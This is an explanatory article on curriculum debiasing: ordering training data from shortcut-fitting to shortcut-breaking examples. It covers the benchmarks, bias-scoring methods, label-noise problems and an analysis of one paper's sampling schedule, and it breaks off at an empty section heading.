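# Training classifiers on biased examples first and unbiased examples later to reduce shortcut learning

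## Shortcuts, biased examples and the idea of ordering them

Neural classifiers often learn patterns in their training data that are not part of the task, and they fail on new data where those patterns no longer hold. One proposed remedy is to train the network first mostly on examples that fit the misleading pattern, then on a growing share of examples that break it. Lao and colleagues (2021) tried a version of this on questions about images, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried another on language tasks in *Curriculum Debiasing*.

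Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), illustrates the problem. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system can get this pair right without working out who paid whom, just by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The same check gives the wrong answer for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted how often the check works in MNLI, a large crowdsourced training set. Among pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis, 2,158 are labelled entailment and 261 are labelled neutral or contradiction, so the check is right about nine times in ten.

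The link between overlap and entailment is a *spurious correlation*, a link between an input feature and the label that holds in most training data but is not part of the task. *Shortcut learning* means predicting from such a link instead of the features that define the task. The 2,158 pairs are *biased examples*, which the shortcut labels correctly. The 261 are *unbiased examples*, a term for any example the shortcut labels wrongly or cannot label. Some papers use "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" instead.

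An example is "unbiased" only relative to a particular shortcut, and a different shortcut may still classify it correctly. Of the 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". Word overlap gets these wrong, but another crude rule, that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction, gets them right. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network could learn the negation rule for such pairs and keep using overlap everywhere else.

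*In-distribution (ID) accuracy* is accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data, where the shortcut still works. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* here means accuracy on test data designed so that the shortcut fails.

### Test sets on which the shortcut fails

For MNLI, the OOD test is HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. Every hypothesis reuses words from its premise, and the premise entails it in half the pairs. HANS has only two labels, so a prediction of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "non-entailment". Random guessing scores 50%, and so does a model that always predicts entailment when the words overlap. A score near 50% may therefore come from consistent use of the shortcut, and it often does. For example, BERT, a pretrained language model that was then state of the art, was nearly always right on the entailed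 half but right on 0% of the pairs that swap subject and object.

In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, a model reads a claim and a piece of evidence, but it can take a shortcut by ignoring the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in training claims are in claims labelled "refutes". BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claims alone, compared with 33.3% for always choosing one label. Their FEVER-Symmetric set pairs each claim with evidence for it and evidence against it, so guessing from the claim alone gives only 50% accuracy.

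QQP contains some 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled for whether they mean the same, and the shortcut is again word overlap. Its OOD counterpart is *PAWS*, which Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) made by scrambling word order to get pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT trained on QQP scores over 90% on QQP and 33% on the PAWS pairs that come from Quora. Only 31.3% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. A rise from 33% to 50% could therefore come just from predicting "not a paraphrase" more often. The commonly used test set is also small, at 677 pairs, as *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) notes.

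VQA-CP regroups a dataset of questions about photographs so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For "what sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" at test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) tested a rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question type. Its accuracy was 35% on the original data and 8% on the regrouped data. The accuracy of one widely used model of the time fell from 56% to 27%.

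Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created Waterbirds, the only pure image dataset of the five, by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, while at test the split is even, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst. An ordinary network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Three species labelled "waterbird" are really landbirds, so small differences on this dataset deserve some caution. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical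 Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrects this error in some of its experiments.

### Why ordinary training favours the shortcut

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. When nine in ten of the relevant examples fit the shortcut, a network can remove most of the loss by following it, and the few examples that break it have little effect on the average. But frequency is only part of the explanation. In 2020, Nam, Cha and colleagues, in *Learning from Failure*, trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own colour. Networks that had to name the digit reached 50% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, against 96% for networks trained on data without the correlation. When the networks had to name the colour instead, with the digit as the potential shortcut, accuracy stayed at almost 100%, even though the correlation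 was just as strong. They concluded that a spurious correlation does harm only when it is easier to learn than the task.

They also tracked the loss during training. With a harmful shortcut, the loss on biased examples fell quickly to near zero. The loss on unbiased examples first rose, and began to fall only after the network had fitted the biased ones. So the network relied most heavily on the shortcut early in training. When the correlation was harmless, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

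Results that Sagawa and colleagues had published the year before, for a different purpose, show a similar pattern. Their ordinary Waterbirds network had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% when they stopped training after a few epochs (passes through the data) and 60.0% when they trained it to convergence. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, the figures were 25.0% and 41.1%. On MNLI, where they grouped examples by label and negation, stopping early made no real difference (66.0% and 65.7%), so the pattern is common but not universal.

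Whether a network's early reliance on a shortcut fades on its own seems to depend on how strong the correlation is. *Complexity Matters*, a 2024 study of feature learning under spurious correlations, tracked the weights in the part of a network that encodes the shortcut. With a strong correlation, these weights stayed large even after long training, but with a weak one they shrank as the network learned the task.

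### Remedies that stress unbiased examples from the start

The usual response is to make unbiased examples count for more throughout training. *Reweighting* does this by multiplying each example's loss by a weight. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to FEVER claims that contain a phrase usually associated with one label but have a different label. After reweighting, the share of "did not" occurrences in claims labelled "refutes" fell from 83% to 35%, close to the one-third expected if the three labels were equally likely.

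*Product of experts* needs a second model that has learned the shortcut. For a given example, let *p* be the main model's probabilities over the labels and *b* those of the biased model. Training applies the loss to the combination

p′ = softmax(log p + log b),

which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling so that they sum to one. At test time the main model works alone.

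Combining the main model with a biased model makes the main model learn mostly from examples that the shortcut does not predict correctly. For example, with three labels, a main model that is still undecided gives each a probability of 1/3. Its ordinary loss is −ln(1/3), about 1.10, on any example. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so does the combination, and the loss is only 0.11. If the biased model gives it 0.05, the loss is 3.00. The training signal on the correct label's score is one minus its combined probability, which is 0.10 for the biased example and 0.95 for the unbiased one, compared with 0.67 for both in ordinary training.

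These methods raise OOD accuracy but usually lower ID accuracy. Reweighting took BERT from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new pairs in FEVER-Symmetric and from 86.2% to 84.6% on ordinary FEVER data. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found that product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.2% but lowered accuracy on the MNLI test set by 1.6 points. The gains on FEVER vary a good deal. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a gain of 9.8 points on the symmetric set with a biased model that reads only the claim. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) used a small general-purpose network as the biased model, without specifying the shortcut in advance, and raised the symmetric score from 55.1% to 60.0%, while ID accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 82.0%.

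Utama and colleagues traced the drop in ID accuracy on MNLI largely to the biased examples themselves. These examples give the main model little training signal for learning to solve them, which in effect shrinks the training set. Adding the biased model back at test time restored ID accuracy but also brought back the poor HANS result. The trade-off was starker on PAWS, where accuracy on non-paraphrases rose from 9.8% to 49.9% but accuracy on true paraphrases fell from 96.9% to 71.0%. That looks at least partly like a shift towards predicting "not a paraphrase".

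Debiasing does not always reduce ID accuracy, though. Utama and colleagues also trained a model on softened targets, which called for less confidence on biased examples but kept them in the training signal. It reached 69.1% on HANS with no loss on MNLI. On QQP, even this method reduced ID accuracy. They attributed this to a shortage of unbiased examples, since a classifier using only overlap features could correctly label almost 80% of the QQP training pairs. Reordering the data therefore has to be compared with methods like this one as well as with the older remedies.

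### Putting biased examples first

The idea of ordering comes from *curriculum learning*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2009. In curriculum learning, a model trains on easy examples before difficult ones, which may help it generalise better. A common method sorts the data into buckets by difficulty, starts with the easiest bucket and adds the harder ones step by step. If a shortcut is easier to learn than the task, the easy examples are those a model can classify correctly using the shortcut. An easy-to-difficult curriculum then becomes a *biased-to-unbiased order*, in which the share of unbiased examples rises over time. In a *reverse order*, that share falls.

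Lee and colleagues focused on *parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT), which adapts a pretrained model by training a small set of parameters and leaving the rest unchanged, so that each new task takes up little storage. *Adapters* are small extra layers inserted into the network. *LoRA* keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a correction to them, which is the product of two much smaller matrices. In their BERT models, adapters had 0.81% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, and LoRA had 0.53%. Both methods fitted biased examples about as readily as full fine-tuning did, but they were slow to fit unbiased ones.

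The hypothesis behind a biased-to-unbiased order is that a network learns more than the shortcut from biased examples. A photograph of a waterbird on water still shows a waterbird, so a network may learn what such a bird looks like even while its predictions follow the background. The unbiased examples that come later would then only have to move weight from the background to the bird. However, the order could also make shortcut learning worse, because networks already rely on the shortcut most at the beginning of training, when this order withholds much of the evidence against it.

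Lee and colleagues base this on *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). In that paper, a network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey raised this to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The same change raised the accuracy of a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds from 38.4% to 94%. Retraining only the last layer, on a small dataset in which every group was equally common, was enough to make the predictions depend on the bird.

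That supports the first half of the hypothesis for networks that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. It does not test the effect of order, because the mix of examples stayed the same throughout training. Other work limits how far the finding extends. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the task features only if they predict the label with much less noise than the spurious features do. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data, among other settings, and found that it improved performance on the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

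Kirichenko and colleagues tested images made of two halves, with a simple digit on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the task. When the two halves were 95% or 99% correlated, they could recover the task feature from the network's internal features almost perfectly. At 100%, they still could when the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or a truck. A schedule that starts with only biased examples keeps the correlation at 100% throughout that phase.

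## Scoring how biased each training example is

Ordering examples from biased to unbiased requires a *bias score*, a number that estimates how well the shortcut alone predicts an example's label. This score is easy to assign in Waterbirds because its creators chose the backgrounds. Most datasets don't record which examples fit the shortcut, so researchers infer it from a hand-written rule or from other models' predictions.

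### Hand-written rules

Lee and colleagues wrote one rule for MNLI and one for FEVER. The MNLI rule is the word-overlap check described earlier, and it gives 1,807 biased and 295 unbiased examples. McCoy and colleagues got 2,158 biased and 261 unbiased examples from what looks like the same check, so details such as how to split a sentence into words probably affect the counts.

The FEVER rule uses bigrams (two-word phrases) that tend to occur with the label "refutes". It ranks them by local mutual information, which is high for phrases that are both common and skewed towards one label. Claims with more than one of the top ten bigrams count as biased if they are labelled "refutes" (3,959 claims) and as unbiased otherwise (1,476). Lee and colleagues excluded any claim from the unbiased group if it also contains a top-ten bigram for one of the other two labels. A phrase-based shortcut could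 classify such a claim correctly.

Anyone can check a rule like this by reading the examples, but it covers little of the data. The two MNLI groups make up about 0.5% of the training set, and the two FEVER groups about 2%. The rule doesn't score the other examples, and it works only for shortcuts that are already known. Lee and colleagues used these groups to plot how fast networks fit each kind of example, but they needed a score for every example to order the training data.

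### The predictions of a limited model

Each example's bias score came from an *auxiliary model*, which was deliberately limited and trained to exploit shortcuts. The score is the probability that this model gives to the correct label. A score of 0.95 suggests that the shortcut was enough to find the label, and a score of 0.10 suggests that it pointed to a wrong one. The auxiliary model was BERT-tiny, which has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the BERT model to be debiased.

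Researchers limit an auxiliary model mainly by making it small, training it for few epochs or giving it little data. All three rely on the shortcut being simpler than the task. A small network may be able to learn a rule about shared words but not to work out who paid whom. A small sample still shows the shortcut clearly but contains almost no exceptions. A random hundred Waterbirds training images, for example, include about one waterbird on land. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) mentions another option, generalised cross-entropy, which Nam and colleagues used. This loss function gives more influence to examples the model already gets right, which amplifies its early preference for the shortcut.

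Stopping early works because networks tend to fit biased examples first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove this for an idealised, very wide network with two classes. Let α be the share of biased examples, and let βₛ and β꜀ be the strengths of the spurious and the task feature. If

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀,

then at the start of training there is a period in which the expected loss is below log 2 on every biased example and above log 2 on every unbiased one. (Log 2, about 0.69, is the loss of a model with no preference between the two classes.) With 95% biased examples, the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the task feature. With 75%, it has to be twice as strong. The theorem guarantees that the period exists but not that it lasts long, which leaves the question of when to stop.

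Lee and colleagues tested how much the choice of auxiliary model matters by replacing BERT-tiny with the larger BERT-small. Their baseline row, "None", has the same four figures they report elsewhere for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size of its corrections during training. But the BERT-tiny figures are for their method applied to plain LoRA, so plain LoRA is the fairer baseline. The table shows both baselines, with accuracy in per cent.

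| Training | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | QQP (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 83.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 | 34.1 |
| AdaLoRA (the "None" row) | 83.6 | 53.2 | 88.0 | 34.3 |
| Ordered, scores from BERT-small | 83.6 | 60.6 | 88.2 | 39.1 |
| Ordered, scores from BERT-tiny | 84.3 | 58.2 | 91.1 | 41.5 |

Either auxiliary model gives higher OOD accuracy than both baselines. Accuracy with the larger one is 2.4 points higher on HANS and 2.4 points lower on PAWS, where the difference is only about 16 question pairs. The choice of baseline matters most for ID accuracy on QQP, where BERT-small appears to gain 0.2 points over "None" but loses 1.8 against plain LoRA. Lee and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend much on the auxiliary model, which is reasonable for OOD accuracy, though they tested only two small BERT models. They did not check the scores against their own rule-based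 groups, so the results do not show how many unbiased examples the scores identify.

In *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how well unbiased examples can be identified, using datasets of coloured digits and celebrity photographs where the unbiased examples are already known. They ranked the training examples by how unbiased each one looked and computed the ranking's average precision, which is 100% if every unbiased example comes before every biased one. Unbiased examples made up 2% of the digits and 1% of the photographs, so a random ranking would score about 2% and 1%.

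| Source of the scores | Coloured digits | Celebrity photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 27.0 | 13.3 |
| Network with generalised cross-entropy | 37.0 | 27.8 |
| Network stopped early | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary network, scores averaged over epochs | 53.8 | 46.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues' full method | 98.8 | 67.6 |

The ordinary network does badly because a large network eventually memorises the unbiased examples too, and then gives their labels a high probability. The full method counters this in three ways. It trains the auxiliary model only on examples whose labels that model already predicts with confidence. It also trains a second network, and when only one of the two is confident about an example, that network is made to unlearn the example. Finally, it averages the scores over many epochs, so there is no need to choose exactly when to stop training.

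The scores are much less reliable on photographs than on digits. With a fixed cut-off, 99.9% of the digits that the method flagged as unbiased were unbiased, and it found 84.8% of all unbiased digits. On a version of Waterbirds, 77.7% of the flagged images were unbiased, and the method found about two-thirds of all unbiased images. It found half of the unbiased images among the celebrity photographs.

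Debiasing with poor scores can also make a classifier less accurate than not debiasing at all. Zhao and colleagues fed each set of scores into the same debiasing method, which balances the influence of the two groups during training. The final classifier reached 49.2% accuracy on unbiased test data when the scores came from the ordinary network, which identified only 0.8% of the unbiased digits. Accuracy was 73.6% with ordinary training without debiasing and 89.5% with debiasing using the best scores.

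### Comparing predictions with and without the image

In questions about images, the shortcut uses only one part of the input, the question. A score can therefore compare what a model predicts with and without the image. Lao and colleagues used such a score in their 2021 method, and Lao (2023), in *Exploring deep learning for multimodal understanding*, derives it from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much knowing x raises the probability of y:

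pmi(x; y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)].

Let *a* be the correct answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question. The information that image and question together give about the answer is log [P(a | V, Q) / P(a)]. The question alone gives log [P(a | Q) / P(a)]. Subtracting the second from the first cancels P(a) and leaves the *Visual Sensitive Coefficient*:

VSC = log [P(a | V, Q) / P(a | Q)].

A higher coefficient means a less biased example, the opposite of the bias score above. The coefficient is near zero when the image adds nothing to the question, which marks a biased example, and high when the answer depends on the image. It is negative when the model would do better without the image. In Lao's examples, "how many" questions with the common answer "2" get low values, and those with the answer "12" get high ones.

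Both probabilities come from networks trained together on the full dataset for 12 epochs, one using the image and the question, the other using only the question. The coefficient therefore depends on what the first network has learned. If it has learned only the shortcut, its predictions will resemble those of the question-only network, and even an unbiased example will have a coefficient near zero.

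In an invented example, the question is "What colour is the sky?" and the photograph shows a blue sky. The full model gives "blue" a probability of 0.80 and the question-only model gives it 0.75, so the coefficient is log(0.80/0.75), or about 0.06. For a photograph of a red sky, the full model gives "red" a probability of 0.20 and the question-only model gives it 0.02, so the coefficient is log(0.20/0.02), or about 2.3. The full model would still get this question wrong, but the image has made the correct answer ten times as likely.

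The simpler alternative is the full model's training error, −log P(a | V, Q), which measures how hard an example is, whatever the reason. It is 0.22 for the blue sky and 1.61 for the red one, so it ranks the two photographs in the same order as the coefficient. The rankings differ in other cases. If the full model had learned to recognise red skies and had given "red" 0.90, the training error would drop to 0.11, below the blue sky's 0.22, while the coefficient would rise to 3.8. If a photograph is too blurred to help and both models give the correct answer 0.02, the training error is 3.9 and the coefficient is zero.

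Lao compared the two scores in a simplified version of the method, which first trains on everything and then only on answers whose score reaches a threshold. Lao tested both scores at the same nine thresholds, from 0 to 2. On the second version of VQA-CP, the best overall accuracy was 59.0% with the coefficient and 55.5% with training error. On the first version, it was 60.3% and 58.4%. The larger gap at threshold 0 on the second version, 55.3% against 41.2%, is uninformative because training error is never below zero. With training error, that threshold therefore drops no answers, and 41.2% is roughly the accuracy of the model without any debiasing.

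The coefficient's advantage is also less uniform than the best results suggest. On the second version, at the threshold that was best for both scores, training error did better on yes/no questions (86.3% against 82.8%) but much worse on counting questions (29.4% against 46.7%). On the first version, training error did better overall at the two highest thresholds. The same threshold also removes a different share of the data under each score, so results at equal thresholds depend on both how well the score ranks examples and how much data is left. Comparing each score's best result avoids some of this problem, and the coefficient does better on both datasets in that comparison.

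Computing the coefficient requires a part of the input that contains the shortcut and little else. FEVER would be suitable, since a model can take the claim as input without the evidence. Word overlap is harder to isolate because it depends on both sentences, and so is the background in Waterbirds because it is in the same image as the bird.

### Hard, rare and mislabelled examples

An auxiliary model can give the correct label a high probability without relying on the shortcut. If a waterbird stands on land but its webbed feet fill the frame, even a weak network may recognise it, and the image is then wrongly scored as biased. The reverse error is probably more common, in which an unusual species on the expected background looks unbiased because the auxiliary model has trained on few similar images. When Zhao and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for including examples in the auxiliary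 model's training, the model no longer trained on the harder biased examples and later scored them as unbiased.

Fazla and Hashemi give each example two scores. They first train a network to learn the shortcut by increasing the weight of low-loss examples after every epoch. Then they train a second network in combination with the first, much as in product of experts, so that it has to learn what the shortcut doesn't explain. An example's average loss under the first network estimates how hard its spurious feature is, and its average loss under the second estimates how hard its task feature is.

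They compared the second score on Waterbirds with the losses of a network trained on the birds without backgrounds. For the 100 images with the highest second score, the cosine similarity between the scores and the losses was 0.918. This result is encouraging, but losses are never negative, and lists of non-negative numbers tend to have high cosine similarity anyway. The second score could be useful in the first phase of a biased-to-unbiased order. Fazla and Hashemi argue that networks learn the shortcut mainly from examples with an easy spurious feature and a difficult task feature, and a single score cannot be used to distinguish these from biased examples whose task feature is also easy.

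Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Suppose a two-class dataset has 950 biased and 50 unbiased examples, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. About 47 biased examples contradict the shortcut only because they are mislabeled, and about 47 unbiased examples contradict it with correct labels. A perfect detector of examples that contradict the shortcut would return both groups, so half the labels in its set would be wrong.

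Limiting the auxiliary model does not help here, and early stopping may even make mislabelled examples stand out more. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), networks trained with 20% of the labels randomly corrupted still predicted the correct label for 96.3% of the corrupted examples after five epochs. They began to memorise the wrong labels only around epochs 10 to 12. An auxiliary model stopped at epoch five would therefore give almost every wrong label a low probability, just as it does for the label of an unbiased example. This order depends on the training set-up, though. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels first when every update used the whole training set.

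Mislabelled examples can severely harm debiasing. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) tested several methods on digits where every image of a class had the same colour, but 1% of the images received a random label, so the mislabelled images were the only ones whose colour did not match their label. Training with Nam and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to examples that an auxiliary model gets wrong, collapsed after a few iterations and never recovered. Using less extreme data, Ahn and Yun (2022) found in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* that this method and *Just Train Twice* both fell below ordinary training as label noise increased.

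Ahn and Yun tried cleaning the labels first with several denoising methods, which removed nearly all the wrong labels but also discarded unbiased examples, because both kinds are hard to learn. They instead propose a score that ignores the label. They train an auxiliary model on low-loss examples and measure the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes. A camel in the desert with the wrong label "horse" still gets a confident prediction of "camel", so its entropy is low and it counts as biased. A camel in a forest should get a less confident prediction and so a higher entropy. In their tests, the entropy scores separated biased from unbiased examples regardless of label errors. The score would fail on an unbiased example that the auxiliary model gets confidently wrong, such as a waterbird on land that it classifies as a landbird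 with near certainty.

Recent work mostly uses information other than a single model's errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) weights training examples by how well their features match a small reference set made up mostly of unbiased groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also starts from a small, carefully labelled set, and gives almost all mislabelled minority examples a weight near zero. Both methods need someone to record the spurious feature for at least some examples, which auxiliary models were meant to avoid. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) avoids such annotations in training. It uses several representations of the same images to propose possible biases and then tests each one, because a split based on one representation may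 reflect noise or ordinary variation.

The Visual Sensitive Coefficient may offer some protection against wrong labels. When neither model predicts an example's wrong label, the ratio stays near one and the example does not look unbiased. But if the full model memorises the wrong label from details of the image, the question-only model cannot do the same because it does not see the image, so the coefficient rises.

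In a biased-to-unbiased order, these errors would matter most late in training, when the network is supposed to be moving away from the shortcut. Low-scoring examples become more common towards the end, so wrong labels would make up a growing share of the data. Lee and colleagues did not test their method with added label noise.

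## Sampling that shifts from biased to unbiased examples

Lee and colleagues use the bias scores to draw a new training set for each epoch, with a growing share of unbiased examples. They chose this over the usual method of adding groups of harder examples to the easier ones. That method keeps the easiest examples in training throughout, which can make a network overfit to them.

### The sampling rule

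The auxiliary model scores every example once, before the main training starts. At epoch *t* of *T*, an example with bias score *p* has a sampling probability

P = α · p^S, where S = β − 2t/T.

The main network trains on the drawn examples for one epoch, and the next epoch begins with a new draw and a smaller S. The settings α and β stay fixed during training (they are unrelated to the symbols in Fazla and Hashemi's theorem). A smaller α lowers every probability, so each epoch uses less of the data. S starts at β and falls by 2 over the whole run.

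The exponent S controls the shift from biased to unbiased examples. When S is 1, an example's chance of being drawn is proportional to its bias score p. When S reaches 0, every example is equally likely to be drawn, because p^S equals 1 for all of them. When S is below 0, examples with low scores are more likely to be drawn than examples with high scores. For two examples with scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the ratio between their probabilities is 19^S. With β = 1, that ratio is 19 to 1 at the start, 1 to 1 at the midpoint and 1 to 19 at the end.

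The table illustrates this with an invented dataset of 9,000 biased examples that all score 0.95 and 1,000 unbiased examples that all score 0.05. It gives the expected draw for α = 0.5 and β = 1. The calculation does not come from Lee and colleagues, and it caps probabilities at 1.

| Point in training | S | Biased examples drawn | Unbiased examples drawn | Unbiased share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4,275 | 25 | 0.6% |
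| One quarter | 0.5 | 4,386 | 112 | 2.5% |
| Midpoint | 0 | 4,500 | 500 | 10% |
| Three quarters | −0.5 | 4,617 | 1,000 | 18% |
| End | −1 | 4,737 | 1,000 | 17% |

### Probabilities above one

At the end of training, the formula gives each unbiased example in this dataset a P of 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and colleagues do not say how they handle such values. The table assumes that P is capped at 1, so these examples are always drawn. Lee and colleagues may instead have divided each value by the sum of all the values and drawn examples with replacement. Unbiased examples would then make up 68% of the last epoch, and many would appear several times.

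Capping is more likely than dividing by the sum, because dividing would cancel α, and accuracy on HANS changes by 18 points when α changes. Lee and colleagues also describe each epoch as using only a subset of the data. Alternatively, α may set the number of examples drawn, while p^S only determines which ones. Drawing without replacement would give a result similar to capping, because a set of 5,000 examples could include at most 1,000 unbiased ones, as no more exist. Drawing with replacement would make the last epoch 68% unbiased regardless of α.

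With capping, the unbiased share stops rising once every unbiased example is certain to be drawn, which happens about 62% of the way through training in the invented dataset. The number of biased examples never falls, because p^S grows for every example as S decreases. Lee and colleagues describe their method as reducing training on biased examples in later stages, but under capping only the biased examples' share of the epoch falls, not their number. The method would then hold back the unbiased examples at first, add them gradually, and use a random half of the biased examples throughout.

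The cap also means that some examples with different scores have the same sampling probability late in training. With β = 1, an example's probability in the last epoch is α/p, capped at 1, so every example with a score below α is always sampled. If α = 0.5, this includes both an example that scores 0.45 and one that scores 0.05.

### How much of the data to draw

Lee and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 1.0 while keeping β at 1. The results for α = 0.5 are identical to their main result for BERT with an adapter on MNLI, so the sweep appears to use that model and dataset. The second column of the table gives the share of examples in the last epoch that would be unbiased in the invented dataset with capping.

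| α | Unbiased share in last epoch (invented dataset) | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 81.2 | 69.4 |
| 0.2 | 35% | 83.4 | 66.0 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 83.8 | 67.6 |
| 0.4 | 21% | 83.7 | 65.8 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 84.1 | 64.1 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.7 | 13% | 84.3 | 62.3 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 83.8 | 56.2 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 83.4 | 51.6 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 83.4 | 51.2 |

OOD accuracy falls almost steadily as the final unbiased share falls. In the bottom row, with α = 1 and capping, the unbiased share still rises from 0.6% to 10% over the first half of training, but every draw after that includes every example, so the second half is ordinary training. This network scored 51.2% on HANS, compared with 52.5% for an adapter trained without any ordering. If capping is the right reading, a biased first half followed by ordinary training did not improve OOD accuracy, and the gains at smaller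 α depend on giving unbiased examples more than their natural share later in training.

HANS accuracy does not change in proportion to the share, though. It drops by almost 11 points between α = 0.7 and α = 0.9, where the share in the invented dataset barely changes. Real bias scores are spread between 0 and 1, while the invented dataset uses only two values, so the true shares will differ.

α also changes the mix over training as a whole. Counting all the draws in a run on the invented dataset, 24% are unbiased with α = 0.1, 11% with α = 0.5 and 7% with α = 1. A network trained with a constant 24% in every epoch might do just as well on HANS as one that works up from nearly zero to 51%. None of the runs in the sweep kept the mix constant, so the sweep cannot show how much of the gain comes from the order.

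The amount of training probably differed as well. An average epoch on the invented dataset uses about 12% of the data with α = 0.1 and 95% with α = 1. Lee and colleagues trained their adapter on MNLI for 30 epochs, compared with 20 for the baselines, to make up for the smaller epochs, but they do not report changing this number for each value of α. If they kept it at 30, training covered the equivalent of three or four passes through the data with α = 0.1 and almost 29 with α = 1.

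Such short training could explain why ID accuracy is lowest at α = 0.1. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the low accuracy to too little learning from easy examples in the final stage, which fits the numbers equally well. Short training is a less convincing explanation for the high HANS score. In their plain adapter, HANS accuracy kept rising after ID accuracy had peaked, so stopping sooner would have resulted in a lower HANS score.

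### How long to favour biased examples

S crosses zero after a fraction β/2 of training, so β controls how long sampling favours biased examples. With α at 0.4, Lee and colleagues tried β values from 0.5 to 1.5. HANS accuracy stayed between 63.1% and 65.8% for every β up to 1.2, then fell to 57.2% at 1.3, 50.1% at 1.4 and 52.9% at 1.5. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.1% for all values. The phase that favours biased examples could last from 25% to 60% of training with little effect on accuracy, but longer phases removed most or all of the benefit on HANS.

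The mix in the last epoch does not easily explain that fall. The cap applies at every β in this sweep, so the last epoch in the invented dataset is always about 21% unbiased. But a higher β leaves less training at that mix. The unbiased examples all enter the draw after about 65% of training with β = 1, 80% with β = 1.3 and 90% with β = 1.5. Examples with middling scores may also contribute. One that scores 0.5 ends with a probability of 0.80 with β = 1 and 0.57 with β = 1.5.

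Lee and colleagues conclude that training mainly on easy examples for about half of the run works well. Their results support limiting the length of this phase more strongly than they support having it at all, because the shortest phase they tried scored only 2.4 points below the best on HANS. They did not test β = 0, which would start from the natural mix and only raise the unbiased share. A poor result there would have been direct evidence that the biased start helps.

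They also compared the linear schedule with cosine and exponential schedules. The results for the linear schedule match those of their LoRA model.

| Schedule for S | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | QQP (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84.3 | 58.2 | 91.1 | 41.5 |
| Cosine | 83.3 | 57.2 | 90.7 | 40.8 |
| Exponential | 83.4 | 55.2 | 90.2 | 38.7 |

All three schedules scored higher on HANS and PAWS than LoRA without ordering, which scored 51.0% and 34.1%. The linear schedule was best in every column, but its lead over cosine on PAWS is only about five question pairs. Lee and colleagues call the alternatives simple baselines and give no formulas for them. An exponential curve can stay near either end of its range for most of training, so its lower scores may be due more to when the switch happened than to the shape of the curve.

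### Buckets and accumulation

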